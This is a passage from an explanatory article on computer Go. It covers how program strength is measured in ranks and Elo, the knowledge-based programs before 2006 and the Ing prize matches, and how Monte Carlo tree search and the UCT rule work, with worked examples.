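# How much Monte Carlo tree search improved computer Go, 2006 to 2012

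## Go ranks and how a program's strength is measured

After chess programs overtook the best human players, many researchers turned to the board game Go as the next challenge for artificial intelligence. For about thirty years, programmers had written human knowledge of the game into their programs by hand, and the programs played like weak amateurs. In 2006 a few researchers had success with Monte Carlo tree search, in which the program plays thousands of fast, partly random games from the current position and concentrates on the moves that win most often. This method soon displaced the older designs, and by 2012 the best programs were strong amateurs. Judging the size of that improvement requires knowing how Go players measure strength and how well those measures work for programs.

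### The rules

The full-size board is a grid of 19 by 19 lines, with 361 intersections. Black and White take turns placing one stone on an empty intersection, and placed stones never move. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a block, and the empty intersections next to the block are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an opposing block captures it and removes it from the board. Players may not place a stone if its block would have no liberties, unless the move captures stones, and they may not recreate an earlier position.

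A block with two separate enclosed spaces, or eyes, is safe for the rest of the game, because the opponent cannot legally fill either one. Such a block is called alive, and a block that cannot avoid capture is called dead. Judging which blocks are alive is a basic skill in Go.

The game ends when both players pass. They then remove the dead stones and count the score. Under Chinese rules, each player scores a point for every living stone and every intersection those stones surround. Japanese rules instead count surrounded intersections and captured stones, but the winner is usually the same. Moving first gives Black an advantage, so White receives extra points called komi, typically 6½ under Japanese rules and 7½ under Chinese rules. The half point prevents draws.

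People also play on 13×13 and 9×9 boards. A 9×9 game lasts perhaps 40 to 50 moves, compared with 250 or more on the full 19×19 board, and programs became strong on 9×9 first. A good result on 9×9 is not evidence that a program has the same rank on 19×19.

### Ranks and handicap stones

A beginner starts at about 30 kyu, and the number falls as the player improves, down to 1 kyu. The next rank is 1 dan, and dan numbers rise with strength. Most national systems stop at about 7 dan for amateurs, while KGS, an internet Go server, goes up to 9 dan. Professional organisations award separate professional ranks, from 1 to 9 dan.

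Each amateur rank is worth roughly one extra move at the start of the game. KGS's *Rating System* gives the example of a 2 dan playing a 3 kyu, who is four ranks weaker. The 3 kyu therefore takes Black and places four handicap stones before White's first move, which should make the game about even.

Strictly, four stones are worth slightly less than four ranks. In a one-stone handicap, the weaker player takes Black and moves first, and White gets no komi. Black also moves first in an even game, so the handicap only removes the komi, which is worth about half a move. Each further stone adds a whole move, so a handicap of n stones is worth about n−½ moves. Pandanet, another Go server, likewise found that one stone per rank slightly favours the stronger player.

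The same rank can also mean different strengths in different places. In *2021 Rating and rank adjustments*, the Go server OGS projected that its 1 dan would be about 0.7 stones weaker than a European 1 dan and 0.8 stones stronger than an American one. That would put European 1 dans about a stone and a half above American 1 dans. These differences also change over time. A 2020 report on the rating system of the European Go Federation (EGF) found that deflation had widened the gap between European ranks and those elsewhere.

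### Elo ratings, and why a stone has no fixed Elo value

An Elo rating is a number whose difference from another player's rating predicts how often each of them wins. If A and B stand for the two ratings,

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)).

A program rated 2000 that plays one rated 1800 has B − A = −200, so its chance of winning is 1/(1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 76%. A lead of 500 points gives about 95%. The formula uses only the difference between ratings, so whoever runs an Elo list has to set one player's rating to an arbitrary number to anchor the scale.

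A handicap stone is worth more Elo points at higher ranks, because stronger players are more consistent. Beginners make so many large mistakes that a slightly better beginner often loses, whereas an expert with a small advantage usually keeps it. The European Go Database, which publishes the method behind Europe's official ratings, accounts for this. It gives a 20 kyu a 37.8% chance of beating a player one grade stronger in an even game, a 1 dan 26.9% and a 7 dan 19.3%. By the Elo formula, one grade is therefore worth about 87 points at 20 kyu, 174 at 1 dan and 248 at 7 dan.

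A gain of 300 Elo points would thus lift a 20 kyu player by about three ranks and a 7 dan player by little more than one. European ratings resemble Elo ratings, but their spacing of 100 points per grade is a convention, and their formula differs from the one above. Pratesi argues in *The Go Ranking System of Robert Ryder* that fitting Elo ratings to stone ranks in this way leads to compromise and confusion, because the two kinds of interval are not linearly related.

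### Matches against ranked humans

The most direct test of a program is a game against a person of known rank, with enough handicap stones to make it close. Nick Wedd collected the public games of this kind on computer-go.info. To put them on one graph he needed a common scale, and computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* sets out his conversion rules:

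- One amateur grade equals one handicap stone, and a stone means the same at every level of strength.
- A handicap of n stones counts as n−½.
- One professional grade equals a third of a stone.
- Professional 1 dan equals amateur 6⅓ dan, which makes professional 9 dan equal to amateur 9 dan.

HandTalk, the leading program of 1997, played a prize match that November against three Taiwanese inseis, or trainee professionals, taking an 11-stone handicap. It won two games and lost one. Wedd treats the inseis as amateur 6 dans. Eleven stones count as 10½ grades, and 10½ grades below 6 dan is halfway between 5 kyu and 6 kyu (five grades down is 1 dan and six is 1 kyu). Wedd rounds this to 6 kyu. He then allows a margin of one stone on each side, so the two wins make it slightly improbable that HandTalk was 7 kyu or weaker, and the loss makes it slightly improbable that it was 5 kyu or stronger.

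The same arithmetic applies to games against professionals. If a 9-dan professional is counted as amateur 9 dan, a program that breaks even with one at seven stones is 6½ grades weaker, or about 2½ dan. The European Go Database sets professional 1 dan equal to amateur 7 dan and professional 9 dan 2.4 grades higher, which would make the same program about 2.9 dan.

Wedd acknowledges faults in his data. His human ranks come from various national and server systems, and he treats nearly all of them alike. The programs may be a grade or so weaker than the best of their day. Hardware and time limits also vary widely. In August 2008 the program MoGo played a professional on a supercomputer with 800 nodes of four cores each, and a month later another program, Crazy Stone, played a professional on an eight-core machine. In 2012 the program Zen played one professional with three hours a side and another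 at 30 seconds a move.

Small samples may be the worst problem, since many matches consist of a single game. A program that is a full rank too weak for its handicap still has about a 25% chance of winning a single game and about a 16% chance of winning at least two games out of three. HandTalk's result is weak evidence both because the sample is small and because the handicap was 11 stones, where the assumption that all stones are worth the same is least reliable. The number of stones can also be misreported. The Ing Foundation, which sponsored the HandTalk match, described a handicap of 17 stones as "16 moves", and Wedd thinks this usage may have confused other published accounts. Finally, people can learn to exploit a particular program, which lowers its results.

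### Ranks on KGS

From the mid-2000s, programs could also earn a rank as people do, by playing whichever opponents they met on the KGS server. KGS calculates the probability that A beats B as 1/(1 + e^(k(R_B − R_A))), where R is rank and k sets how strongly a difference in rank affects the result. This is the Elo curve with a different constant. KGS then finds the rank that makes a player's results over the past 180 days most probable, weighting each game according to its age. It counts only 19×19 games with at most six handicap stones.

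According to KGS's *Rating System Math*, the server changes k with the strength of the players but treats every handicap stone as one rank, although the effect is probably not linear beyond a few stones. In *Oddities in KGS ranking system*, a Go forum thread, a player points out that under this system a 2 dan should win half the games against a 7 dan with five stones, and 79% with six. He doubts that one more stone could matter so much. By the Elo formula, the increase is worth about 230 points, close to the European figure for one grade at that level.

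A KGS rank is based on far more games than an exhibition match. Gelly and Silver (2011), in *Monte-Carlo tree search and rapid action value estimation in computer Go*, credit a program with a rank only from the date when it had held that rank for 20 consecutive games. They warn that the programs used different time controls, which may affect their ranks, and that some played more regularly than others, which may affect the dates. Hardware was not controlled either. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, a survey of how quickly software improves, notes that programs on KGS could run on any machine and tended to get better ones for important competitions. For the years before programs played on KGS, Grace passes on a warning from David Fotland, who wrote the program The Many Faces of Go, that strength estimates are poor because programs seldom entered human tournaments.

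Fotland also gave an example of how easily the settings can spoil a test. In *40-core Pachi on KGS*, Baudis (2010) told a mailing list how his program Pachi had done against people on the server. Fotland replied that human dan players had done surprisingly well against his own program overnight, and concluded that programs were weaker than others had claimed. He retracted this twenty minutes later because his program had been counting by Chinese rules while the server counted by Japanese rules, and many of the games had a komi of 0.5 instead of the 6.5 he had expected.

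### Ratings and win rates among programs

On the Computer Go Server (CGOS), programs play only each other, around the clock, in five-minute games on 9×9 and twenty-minute games on 19×19, and the server continually updates their Elo ratings. By convention, the free program GNU Go, set to level 10, has a fixed rating of 1800 on every board size. This rating anchors the scale but doesn't correspond to a particular kyu rank. A program rated 2500 on 9×9 is 700 points above GNU Go on that board, but this rating doesn't measure its strength on 19×19.

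Fixing one program's rating does not stop the rest of the scale from drifting. Coulom (2021), in *CGOS source on github*, compared two entries of his program Crazy Stone, made three years apart with the same neural network and hardware. He put the drift at about 450 points and called the server's all-time ranking "a bit meaningless". Hiroshi Yamashita, who runs the server, raised one program's fixed rating by 568 points to match a separate calculation. He explained that the arrival of a much stronger program compresses the scores near the top. By then the best programs had passed 4000. In 2010 the best 9×9 programs were rated about 2700, much nearer the anchor, so the distortion was probably smaller.

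The simplest measure is the share of games a program wins against GNU Go. Developers could run thousands of these games on their own machines and control the hardware and the amount of search. Gelly and Silver played 2,300 games for each setting when they compared versions of MoGo on 9×9, enough to measure a win rate near 50% to within about one percentage point, or 7 Elo. They also listed some of MoGo's win rates alongside its CGOS ratings. The third column below adds the rating that each win rate implies by the Elo formula, with GNU Go at 1800.

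| MoGo's search on 9×9 (2007) | Wins against GNU Go | Rating implied by the win rate | CGOS rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 simulated games per move | 69% | 1940 | 1960 |
| 10,000 simulated games per move | 82% | 2060 | 2110 |
| 10 minutes per game | 92% | 2220 | 2320 |
| 10 minutes per game, after further tuning | 97% | 2400 | 2480 |

The two measures rank the versions in the same order, but the win rate gives a figure 20 to 100 points lower each time. The win rate also becomes less useful as the program improves. Going from 50% to 51% takes about 7 Elo points, while going from 97% to 98% takes about 70, so a strong program's progress barely changes its win rate.

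Neither measure involves a human opponent, so a gain against programs may not carry over to people. GNU Go makes the same kinds of mistake in every game, and a developer who tests against it every day may produce a program that is mainly good at punishing those mistakes. Programs of similar design may also misjudge the same positions and so fail to expose each other's errors. Gelly and Silver reported both CGOS ratings and KGS ranks, but only the KGS ranks place a program among human players.

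## Programs before 2006 and how fast they improved

Until 2006 the strongest Go programs were knowledge-based, choosing moves by combining hand-written patterns, rules and small searches. A few programmers were already experimenting with random games, but the leading programs did not depend on this method.

David Fotland's The Many Faces of Go was among the best Go programs. *Knowledge Representation in The Many Faces of Go* (Fotland, 1993) describes how it worked after he had spent ten years developing it part time. By then, its playing code alone was about 30,000 lines long. The program had won the United States computer championship three times and held an American rank of 13 kyu.

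### How a program chose its move

Many Faces began each turn by roughly assessing whether the game was in the opening, middle game or endgame, who was ahead, and which groups needed immediate attention. (A group is a set of blocks that live or die together.) This assessment determined which rules applied. When the program was more than 40 points ahead, it played extra moves to secure its captures. When it was far behind, it tried invasions it would normally have avoided as unsound.

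It then drew up a short list of candidate moves. One database held about 36,000 moves from joseki, the standard corner sequences. Another held several hundred patterns, each covering an area of 8 by 8 points. A pattern specified which points had to be black, white or empty, and could add conditions, for example that a certain stone must have at least two liberties. Each pattern came with a small tree of moves to try. About 200 rules suggested other moves, such as extending along the edge or running away with a weak group. Fotland kept the list short because he knew that errors in his scoring of positions could make the program choose a terrible move from a longer one.

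To judge a candidate, the program placed it on an internal board, often with several follow-up moves, and estimated the score in stages:

1. A local search took one block at a time and worked out whether the opponent could capture it. The defender succeeded by reaching five liberties or two eyes.
2. The program judged which blocks the opponent could not cut apart, and joined them into groups.
3. It estimated each group's strength from its eyes, its potential eyes and its room to escape.
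4. Each stone spread "influence" over the surrounding points. The influence was greater for stronger groups and fell with distance.
5. Each point on the board received a value between −1 and +1, depending on how firmly one side controlled it. The sum of these values was the score.

This estimate was accurate only in a quiet position, where no group's fate was in doubt. The program therefore added moves that saved or killed the unsettled groups until the position was quiet, and then took the score. It also gave the side with the initiative a bonus, which fell from 7 points at the start of the game to 1 point by move 220.

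GNU Go, which thirty volunteers had worked on by the mid-2000s, had a similar design. Its manual describes separate databases for general patterns, for moves that attack or defend a block, and for connections. Its developers gradually replaced fixed knowledge with small searches. According to the release notes, version 3.2 searched for combinations of threats, and version 3.4 looked ahead to judge connections and semeai, races in which two groups try to capture each other.

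Adding knowledge was slow and didn't always help. Fotland had his program replay professional games and save the surrounding 8×8 pattern whenever it had failed to consider the professional's move. The patterns were much less useful than he had expected. Many of the moves belonged to fights too large for an 8×8 window, or depended on reading far ahead rather than on the shape of the stones.

Bouzy, who wrote the program Indigo, lists further problems in the lecture slides *Monte-Carlo Tree Search (MCTS) for Computer Go*. A program can divide a board into local fights in more than one way, and if it divides the board badly, it may search the wrong fight. The fights also affect each other. Gaps in the hand-written knowledge made the programs erratic, and the code was hard to maintain. Bouzy places programs of this type at about 10 kyu.

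A game from August 1998 shows how a local judgement can fail. In *Two Representative Computer Go Games*, Müller (2001), an amateur 6 dan, describes giving Many Faces a 29-stone handicap and winning by six points. Most of the program's moves were reasonable, but one of its groups had two areas that each looked like a safe eye, and Müller killed the group by exploiting a hidden dependency between them. Many Faces was not a weak program for its time. It won the annual Ing Cup, the main tournament for Go programs, a few months later.

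### Alpha-beta search in chess and in Go

Chess programs relied on search much more than on knowledge. They tried each legal move, each possible reply, and so on to a fixed depth, then scored the final positions. They worked backwards from those scores, assuming that each side would pick its best move.

Alpha-beta search reaches the same answer with less work. Suppose the program has found that move A leaves it at least 5 points ahead whatever the opponent does. It then finds a reply to move B that leaves it at most 2 points ahead. Move B can't be better than A, so the program skips the remaining replies to B.

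If every position has b legal moves, a full search to depth d must score b^d positions. Alpha-beta search that always tries the best move first scores only 2b^(d/2) − 1 of them, for even d. On average, each extra level then multiplies the work by √b.

A chess position has about 35 legal moves, and √35 is about 6. This agrees with an estimate Grace cites from the computer chess writers Levy and Newborn, that a chess program needs six times the speed to look one level deeper. Grace also reports a 1970s experiment in which versions of the chess program Belle played each other. Each extra level of search was worth about 200 Elo points, at least between ratings of 1400 and 2000. Faster computers therefore made chess programs stronger without any new ideas about chess.

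A position on the full Go board has about 250 legal moves. Even with perfect move ordering, a four-level search has to score about 125,000 positions in Go, against about 2,450 in chess. Each extra level multiplies the work by about √250, or 16, on average, so if processor speed doubles every two years, it takes eight years to gain one level.

Scoring the positions was a bigger problem than the number of them. In chess, adding up the values of the pieces gives a useful score, but in Go the score depends on which groups are alive. If a program mistakes a dead group of ten stones for a living one, its score is wrong by 20 points, not counting the surrounding territory. Many Faces had to run all its local searches and group judgements to score a single position. According to Fotland, a chess program on a personal computer examined about 100,000 positions per move, while Many Faces examined fewer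 than 100. That was too few to score each of the 361 legal moves at the start of a game.

Go also has few quiet positions. A chess program can usually reach one by playing out a few captures. In a Go middle game, several groups may be unsettled at once, each fight may take many moves to resolve, and the result of one can change another.

Alpha-beta search did work for local questions, such as whether White can capture a particular block, because the answer depends on a few nearby moves and the outcome is easy to recognise. Bouzy counts some of these searches among the old programs' strengths because they were accurate and fast. But no one had a reliable way to combine the local answers into a judgement of the whole board. In the abstract of his 2000 review *Computer Go 1984–2000*, Müller wrote that Go programs were far behind programs for most other games in playing strength.

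### The Ing matches

The Ing Foundation of Taiwan ran the longest series of tests against people. The winner of its yearly tournament for programs could play three strong young players, and two wins out of three earned a prize. Each prize could be won only once, and the next required a smaller handicap. The last prize, for winning a match without a handicap, was 40 million Taiwanese dollars, or about 1.6 million US dollars according to Fotland's website, Smart Games.

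The table gives the matches that Wedd's *Human-Computer Go Challenges* (computer-go.info) lists from the first prize onward. Before that, in 1989, Goliath lost a single game at 17 stones to a 16-year-old 6 dan.

| Year | Program | Opponents | Handicap | Games won by the program | Prize (Taiwanese dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Goliath | three young 5 dans | 17 stones | 3 of 3 | 100,000 |
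| 1991 | Goliath | three young 5 dans | 15 stones | 0 of 3 | none |
| 1993 | HandTalk | three 12-year-old 3 dans | 15 stones | 1 of 3 | none |
| 1994 | Go Intellect | three top youth players | 15 stones | 0 of 3 | none |
| 1995 | HandTalk | three youth champions aged 9 and 10 | 15 stones | 2 of 3 | 150,000 |
| 1995 | HandTalk | the same three | 13 stones | 2 of 3 | 200,000 |
| 1996 | HandTalk | three young players | 11 stones | 0 of 3 | none |
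| 1997 | HandTalk | three inseis | 11 stones | 2 of 3 | 250,000 |
| 1998 | Many Faces | three inseis | 9 stones | 0 of 3 | none |
| 1999 | Go4++ | three inseis | 9 stones | 0 of 3 | none |
| 2000 | Wulu | three inseis | 9 stones | 0 of 3 | none |

Grace estimates from this record that programs improved by a bit under one stone a year, in jumps. The smallest handicap at which a program had won a prize fell from 17 stones to 13 in 1995, and at other times it stayed the same for three years. The record is uneven partly because each prize was two stones harder than the one before.

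Wedd's conversion rules give a similar rate of improvement. Goliath beat 5 dans with 17 handicap stones and lost to them with 15, which places it at about 11 or 12 kyu in 1991. HandTalk's match in 1997 places it at 5 or 6 kyu, about six ranks higher than Goliath six years earlier.

The matches in between fit less well. By the same rules, HandTalk's single win against 3 dans in 1993 makes it slightly weaker than Goliath was in 1991. Either programs made no progress for two years, or some of the children's ranks are wrong. The opponents changed from year to year, and a 12-year-old's rank can be out of date within months. Operators' mistakes also affected results. Müller's *Computer Go Game Records* includes a 1988 game in which Codan's programmer resigned for no clear reason. Müller suspects the programmer had forgotten the 17 extra points that Ing's rules gave him for his handicap stones.

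The last three matches are more informative because the programs lost all nine games. Programs strong enough for a nine-stone handicap would have had a 1 in 512 chance of losing them all. The chance would have been about 1 in 13 if they were one rank too weak, with a 25% chance of winning each game, and about 40% if they were two ranks too weak, as HandTalk's win at 11 stones would imply. The matches are consistent with no progress between 1997 and 2000, though they don't rule out a gain of one stone.

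### Estimates for the longer period

For the years before and after the Ing matches, most of the evidence is opinion. Under the heading "Educated Guesswork", Grace plots two sets of strength estimates, one from Fotland and one from Sensei's Library, a reader-written Go wiki. Fotland's warning about the poor data from before KGS applies to both. From all her sources, Grace concludes that Go programs improved by about one stone a year for three decades. That period includes the years after 2006, and improvement before then looks slower.

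A few programs had approximate ranks. The British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs* puts a program that Jon Diamond wrote in the early 1970s at 20 to 25 kyu, and records that another program, Interim.2, had beaten a 22 kyu player by 1978. Many Faces was 13 kyu in 1993. According to its home page, GNU Go 3.6, from November 2004, ranked 8 or 9 kyu on Go servers and was one or two stones weaker than the best commercial programs, which would put those at roughly 6 to 8 kyu.

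Go programs improved from 22 kyu in 1978 to about 7 kyu in 2004, a gain of about 15 ranks in 26 years, or a little over half a stone a year. They improved at about the same rate between 1993 and 2004, gaining five to seven ranks. The ranks come from different systems, and an error of two ranks at either end would change these rates noticeably. Still, one stone a year seems to describe the 1990s Ing matches but not the whole period before 2006.

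### Did progress stall between 2000 and 2006?

Wedd argues on computer-go.info that extra processor power had little effect on Go programs from about 2000 to 2006. The British Go Association's history makes the same claim and adds that programs were still improving in 2006, though more slowly than before. The claim about processors is plausible because processors that double in speed every two years become eight times faster in six years, and a full-board search needed 16 times the computing power to look one level deeper. But programmers can also improve the programs themselves, so slow gains from hardware don't prove that progress stopped.

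The games against people can't settle this. The Ing matches ended in 2000, and Wedd lists only three human games on the full board between then and the end of 2006:

- In 2001 Many Faces beat a Korean trainee professional with 15 stones.
- In 2003 Go++ beat a 5 kyu with nine stones.
- In 2005 Many Faces beat a 13-year-old at the Gifu Challenge Cup in Japan.

By Wedd's rules, the 2001 win shows only that Many Faces was probably not much weaker than 9 or 10 kyu, and the 2003 win shows only that Go++ was probably not much weaker than 13 or 14 kyu. HandTalk had already achieved a better result in 1997, so neither game could have shown progress since then, even if programs had improved a lot.

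The 2005 game might have been more useful, but the accounts conflict. Wedd's list gives a 15-stone handicap and suggests that the boy, officially 1 kyu, was really about 6 dan, which would again make the program about 9 or 10 kyu. But Fotland (2005), in *Gifu Exhibition game*, wrote on the day of the game that he had asked for three or four stones and that a professional had recommended an even game. Winning an even game against a true 1 kyu would put the program near 1 kyu. Fotland attributed the win partly to the boy's nerves at playing on a stage with a professional commenting.

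Comparisons between versions of the same program do show improvement, and GNU Go has a nearly complete series of them. The release dates and the first gain come from GNU Go's development page. The second gain comes from Dan (2002), a developer who reported that version 3.2 could give version 3.0 three or four stones and win most games. The third comes from a contributor to the *Forum for GNU Go* on Sensei's Library.

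| GNU Go version | Released | Gain over the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | February 2000 | not given |
| 3.0 | August 2001 | about 4 stones |
| 3.2 | April 2002 | 3 to 4 stones |
| 3.4 | July 2003 | 1 to 1½ stones |
| 3.6 | November 2004 | stronger, by an undetermined amount |

These gains add up to eight or nine stones in less than four years, much faster than the Ing record. They probably overstate the improvement against other opponents. Another contributor to the Sensei's Library forum, who had written chess programs, pointed out that matches between versions show which one is better but not how much better, because both have the same weaknesses. More importantly, GNU Go was catching up with the commercial programs. If the gains carried over to human ranks, version 2.6 would have been about 17 kyu, far behind the commercial programs of 2000. The gains also shrank as GNU Go approached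 their level.

Many Faces is better evidence because it was already one of the leading programs. In his message about the Gifu game, Fotland also reported that his newest version won 85% of 40 games against version 11, by an average of 25 points. He took this as a gain of about two stones. An 85% win rate corresponds to a gap of about 300 Elo points, or two to three and a half ranks by the European figures for players from 20 kyu to 1 dan. The sample is small and the two versions share weaknesses, but the result is very unlikely to be luck.

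A direct match between GNU Go and Many Faces would have been more useful, but in the one David Doshay reported in March 2005, Many Faces was mistakenly playing at level 3 instead of level 10. Doshay, who was developing another program from GNU Go's code, had found that GNU Go 3.6 won 27 games out of 28. Bump (2005), in *3.4 vs 3.6 against MFG*, was sceptical although he was one of GNU Go's own developers, because he didn't believe GNU Go had ever won a tournament game against Many Faces. Doshay discovered the mistake after Fotland (2005), in *Stupid us*, asked about the time settings. The result therefore doesn't show which program was stronger, and Doshay said the mistake cast doubt on all his earlier comparisons with Many Faces.

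Tournament results are consistent with slow change among the top programs. Bouzy lists the full-board winners of the Computer Olympiad, a yearly contest between game programs, as Go Intellect in 2004, HandTalk in 2005 and GNU Go in 2006. Go Intellect and HandTalk had been winning the Ing tournament more than ten years earlier, and no new design had overtaken them by 2005. Both may have improved a good deal in that time, however, and a tournament ranks only the programs that entered.

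Ranks on KGS would be the best evidence, but they begin too late. Wedd started monthly tournaments for programs there in March 2005, and Grace graphs the entrants' ranks for 2005 and 2006, though many had none. These data cover less than two years, so they can show roughly where the programs stood just before Monte Carlo tree search, but not how fast they had improved since 2000.

Wedd's rules put HandTalk at 5 or 6 kyu in 1997, while GNU Go's developers estimated that the best programs were 6 to 8 kyu in late 2004. HandTalk's rank is probably too high, because it depends on treating 11 handicap stones as worth 10½ ranks, and the tests of Many Faces and GNU Go make it hard to believe that the best programs got no stronger in seven years. The leading programs probably kept improving after 2000, but more slowly than the stone a year they gained in the 1990s.

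## How Monte Carlo tree search works

Monte Carlo tree search plays every line it examines to the end of the game, when the score is easy to count, so it does not have to evaluate unfinished positions. Go programs had used random games to choose moves since 1993, but the early ones built no search tree and were weak.

### Plain Monte Carlo Go

*Monte Carlo Go* (Brügmann, 1993) described the first program of this kind, Gobble. It used a method from statistical physics that starts with very random choices and gradually makes them less random. On each turn, Gobble played several hundred games from the current position to the end, then ranked the moves by the average score of the games in which they appeared. Apart from the rules, its only Go knowledge was a ban on filling its own eyes. Without this ban, no group could stay alive and the random games would never finish.

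Brügmann tested Gobble on the 9×9 board in twenty games against a version of Many Faces that Fotland rated 16 kyu. Gobble needed two or three handicap stones to have a chance of winning. Brügmann estimated its strength at about 25 kyu, slightly better than a person who has played a few games.

The results of random games also vary widely. Brügmann calculated that if they vary by about 100 points, a program needs about 10,000 games to measure a move's value to within one point, because the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of games. Gobble could not play that many on every turn. When Brügmann had it play 10,000 games from the empty board, it rated moves near the centre above moves on the edge, as a Go player would. But it valued the four corner points, which are equivalent by symmetry, at 0.9, 1.3, 1.5 and 2.1 points.

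Coulom (2009), in *The Monte-Carlo Revolution in Go*, recalls that people did not take Gobble seriously. He dates the next attempts to 2000, when a group in Paris that included Bouzy and Bernard Helmstetter took up the idea. Bouzy and Helmstetter (2004), in *Monte-Carlo Go Developments*, reduced it to a simple procedure. The program plays a fixed number of completely random games after each legal move, averages their scores, and chooses the move with the best average.

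The programs Olga and Oleg played 7,000 and 10,000 random 9×9 games per second on a 2 GHz computer. The score of one random game typically differed from the average by about 45 points, so averaging 10,000 games gave a result accurate to about 0.45 points (45/√10,000). At Olga's speed, playing 10,000 games for each of 80 legal moves took nearly two minutes, and a whole 9×9 game took more than two hours. Olga could finish a game in ten minutes by dropping moves as soon as they looked clearly inferior, but this made it five to ten points weaker.

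In 100-game matches on 9×9, Bouzy and Helmstetter found that their programs, Olga and Oleg, were about as strong as Indigo, Bouzy's older program, which contained a great deal of hand-written knowledge. GNU Go 3.2 beat both by more than 30 points on average, a large margin on a board with 81 points. On the full board, Oleg took about three hours per game and lost seven games to GNU Go by an average of 83 points. A later version of Olga, described in Bouzy's *Associating domain-dependent knowledge and Monte Carlo approaches within a go program*, used playouts that were less random and needed a full day for one 19×19 game.

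### Why random replies mislead

Noise was only part of the trouble. Suppose Black can make a move that threatens a large white group. White has 50 legal replies, and only one of them saves the group. Black wins 20% of the random games after that reply and 80% after any other. A random opponent finds the right reply once in 50 times, so the threat has an average win rate of

(49 × 80% + 20%) / 50 = 78.8%.

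A threat that wins 78.8% of its random games looks much better than a solid move that wins 55%, even though the threat is worth only 20% against a competent opponent. Playing more random games doesn't help, because the average converges on 78.8%. Coulom gives the extreme case of a move to which every reply loses at once except one, which wins at once. With 50 possible replies, random games would rate this losing move at 98%.

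In one game that Brügmann analysed, Gobble repeatedly threatened to capture stones when the opponent had an obvious defence. He named such threats as the main reason it lost points in the endgame. Bouzy described Monte Carlo programs as having good global sense and weak tactics.

Bouzy and Helmstetter also found that increasing the number of random games Oleg played per move from 1,000 to 10,000 gained it 12.7 points per 9×9 game, but increasing it again to 100,000 gained only 3.2. Random replies may not fully explain the smaller second gain, because Oleg used Brügmann's shortcut of crediting a game's score to every move in it, which introduces its own errors.

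One remedy is to look two moves ahead, averaging the random games separately for each reply and assuming that the opponent will choose the best one. Bouzy and Helmstetter tried this, and both of their programs became slightly weaker, losing to their one-move versions by about two points per game. One explanation is that the reply that looks best tends to be one whose measured value is too high by chance, so the program overestimates how well the opponent can do. If eleven moves are equally good and each has a measured value with a random error of 1, the highest of the eleven measurements is on average 1.58 too high. Measuring every pair of moves accurately enough to avoid this would take far too many games.

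### Growing a tree

Monte Carlo tree search avoids measuring every pair of moves. It stores the results of earlier games in a tree and uses them to decide which moves deserve more games. Each position in the tree has a count of the playouts (games played out from the current position) that passed through it, and a count of how many of them each side won. The program repeats four steps until its time runs out:

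1. **Select.** Start at the current position. As long as the position is in the tree, choose a move using the stored counts. On Black's turns the choice favours moves with which Black has won often, and on White's turns it favours moves with which White has won often.
2. **Expand.** On reaching a position that is not in the tree, add it.
3. **Play out.** From there, play random or semi-random moves for both sides until the game ends, and count the score.
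4. **Back up.** Return to the positions in the tree that the game passed through, and add one playout to each, plus one win for the side that won.

A program typically adds one position to its search tree per playout, which saves memory. Coulom's first version used even less memory because it added a position only after an earlier random game had visited the preceding one.

As the tree grows, the random part of each game starts further from the root. Near the root, both sides now choose moves that have worked, so the results there come closer to those of sensible play. The tree grows deeper along promising lines than along poor ones. When the search ends, some programs play the move from the current position with the best win rate, and others play the one with the most playouts.

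The simplest rule for step 1 is to always select the move with the highest win rate so far, but one unlucky random game can then rule out the best move. In his lecture slides, Bouzy works through twelve playouts by this rule. Of four possible first moves, two lose their only playout and the program never tries them again, while the other two receive four and five playouts.

### The UCT rule

Kocsis and Szepesvári (2006), in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, proposed a rule that keeps returning to neglected moves. They treated each position as a row of slot machines with unknown odds, a problem that statisticians call a multi-armed bandit. A gambler who wants to win as much as possible must mostly play the machine that has paid best, but must also test the others in case early losses were bad luck. Kocsis and Szepesvári took an existing solution to this problem, called UCB1, and applied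 it at every position in the tree. They named the result UCT, for "UCB applied to trees". In each position the program selects the move with the highest value of

w/n + c·√(log N / n),

where n is the number of playouts that have tried the move, w is the number of those that the player to move won, N is the total number of playouts through the position, and c is a constant. The logarithm is the natural one. An untried move has an infinite bonus, so the program tries every move once before it tries any move twice.

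The first term is the move's win rate. The second is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks when the program tries the move and slowly grows while it tries others. UCB1 sets c to √2, so for a slot machine with fixed odds, the chance that the measured rate is below the true rate by more than the bonus is at most 1/N⁴.

Take a position with three legal moves after 20 playouts, with c = 1:

| Move | Wins / playouts | Win rate | Bonus | Total |
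|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7/10 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 1.25 |
| B | 3/6 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.21 |
| C | 2/4 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 1.37 |

The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.00, so the bonus for C is √(3.00/4), or 0.87. The rule picks C, although A has won more often, because C's win rate is still uncertain after only four playouts. If C wins, its total becomes 1.38 and the rule picks it again. If C loses, its record falls to 2/5 and its total to 1.18, so A is next. If A then loses too, its total drops to 1.17 and the rule picks B, whose total is now 1.22. B's total has risen by 0.01 without any new playouts because N has grown from 20 to 22.

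The constant c controls how often the program explores. With c = 0.5, the three totals in the table would be 0.97, 0.85 and 0.93, so the program would try A next. Programmers set c by experiment. Bouzy reports that a program with a well-tuned c won about 60% of its games against one without this tuning.

*Monte-Carlo Tree Search in Crazy Stone* (Coulom, 2007) illustrates the saving with an example of 30 playouts and three moves. Dividing the playouts equally gives each move 10, of which 9, 3 and 4 are wins. Giving more playouts to the moves that win more often results in 15, 6 and 9 playouts, of which 14, 2 and 4 are wins. Half of the playouts now go to the best move, and the program can use them to examine the opponent's replies.

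UCT also corrects the error in the earlier example of the threat. The 50 white replies are now positions in the tree, and UCT chooses among them for White. At first it tries each reply once, and the threat looks as good as it did before. As the reply that saves the group wins playouts for White, UCT selects it more and more often. Suppose the measured win rates match the true ones and c is 1. Black's average for the threat then falls to about 57% after 1,000 playouts through that move, 27% after 10,000 and 21% after 100,000. Once the average is well below the solid move's 55%, the program switches to the solid move, without having been told which reply is correct or that White will look for it.

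The same rule makes the search very selective. If one move wins 30 percentage points more often than another, then with c = 1 the worse move receives only about 120 of the first 100,000 playouts and about 150 of the first million. Nearly all the computing power therefore goes to good moves, but a good move that does badly in its first hundred playouts may not be tested properly for a very long time.

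### The convergence guarantee

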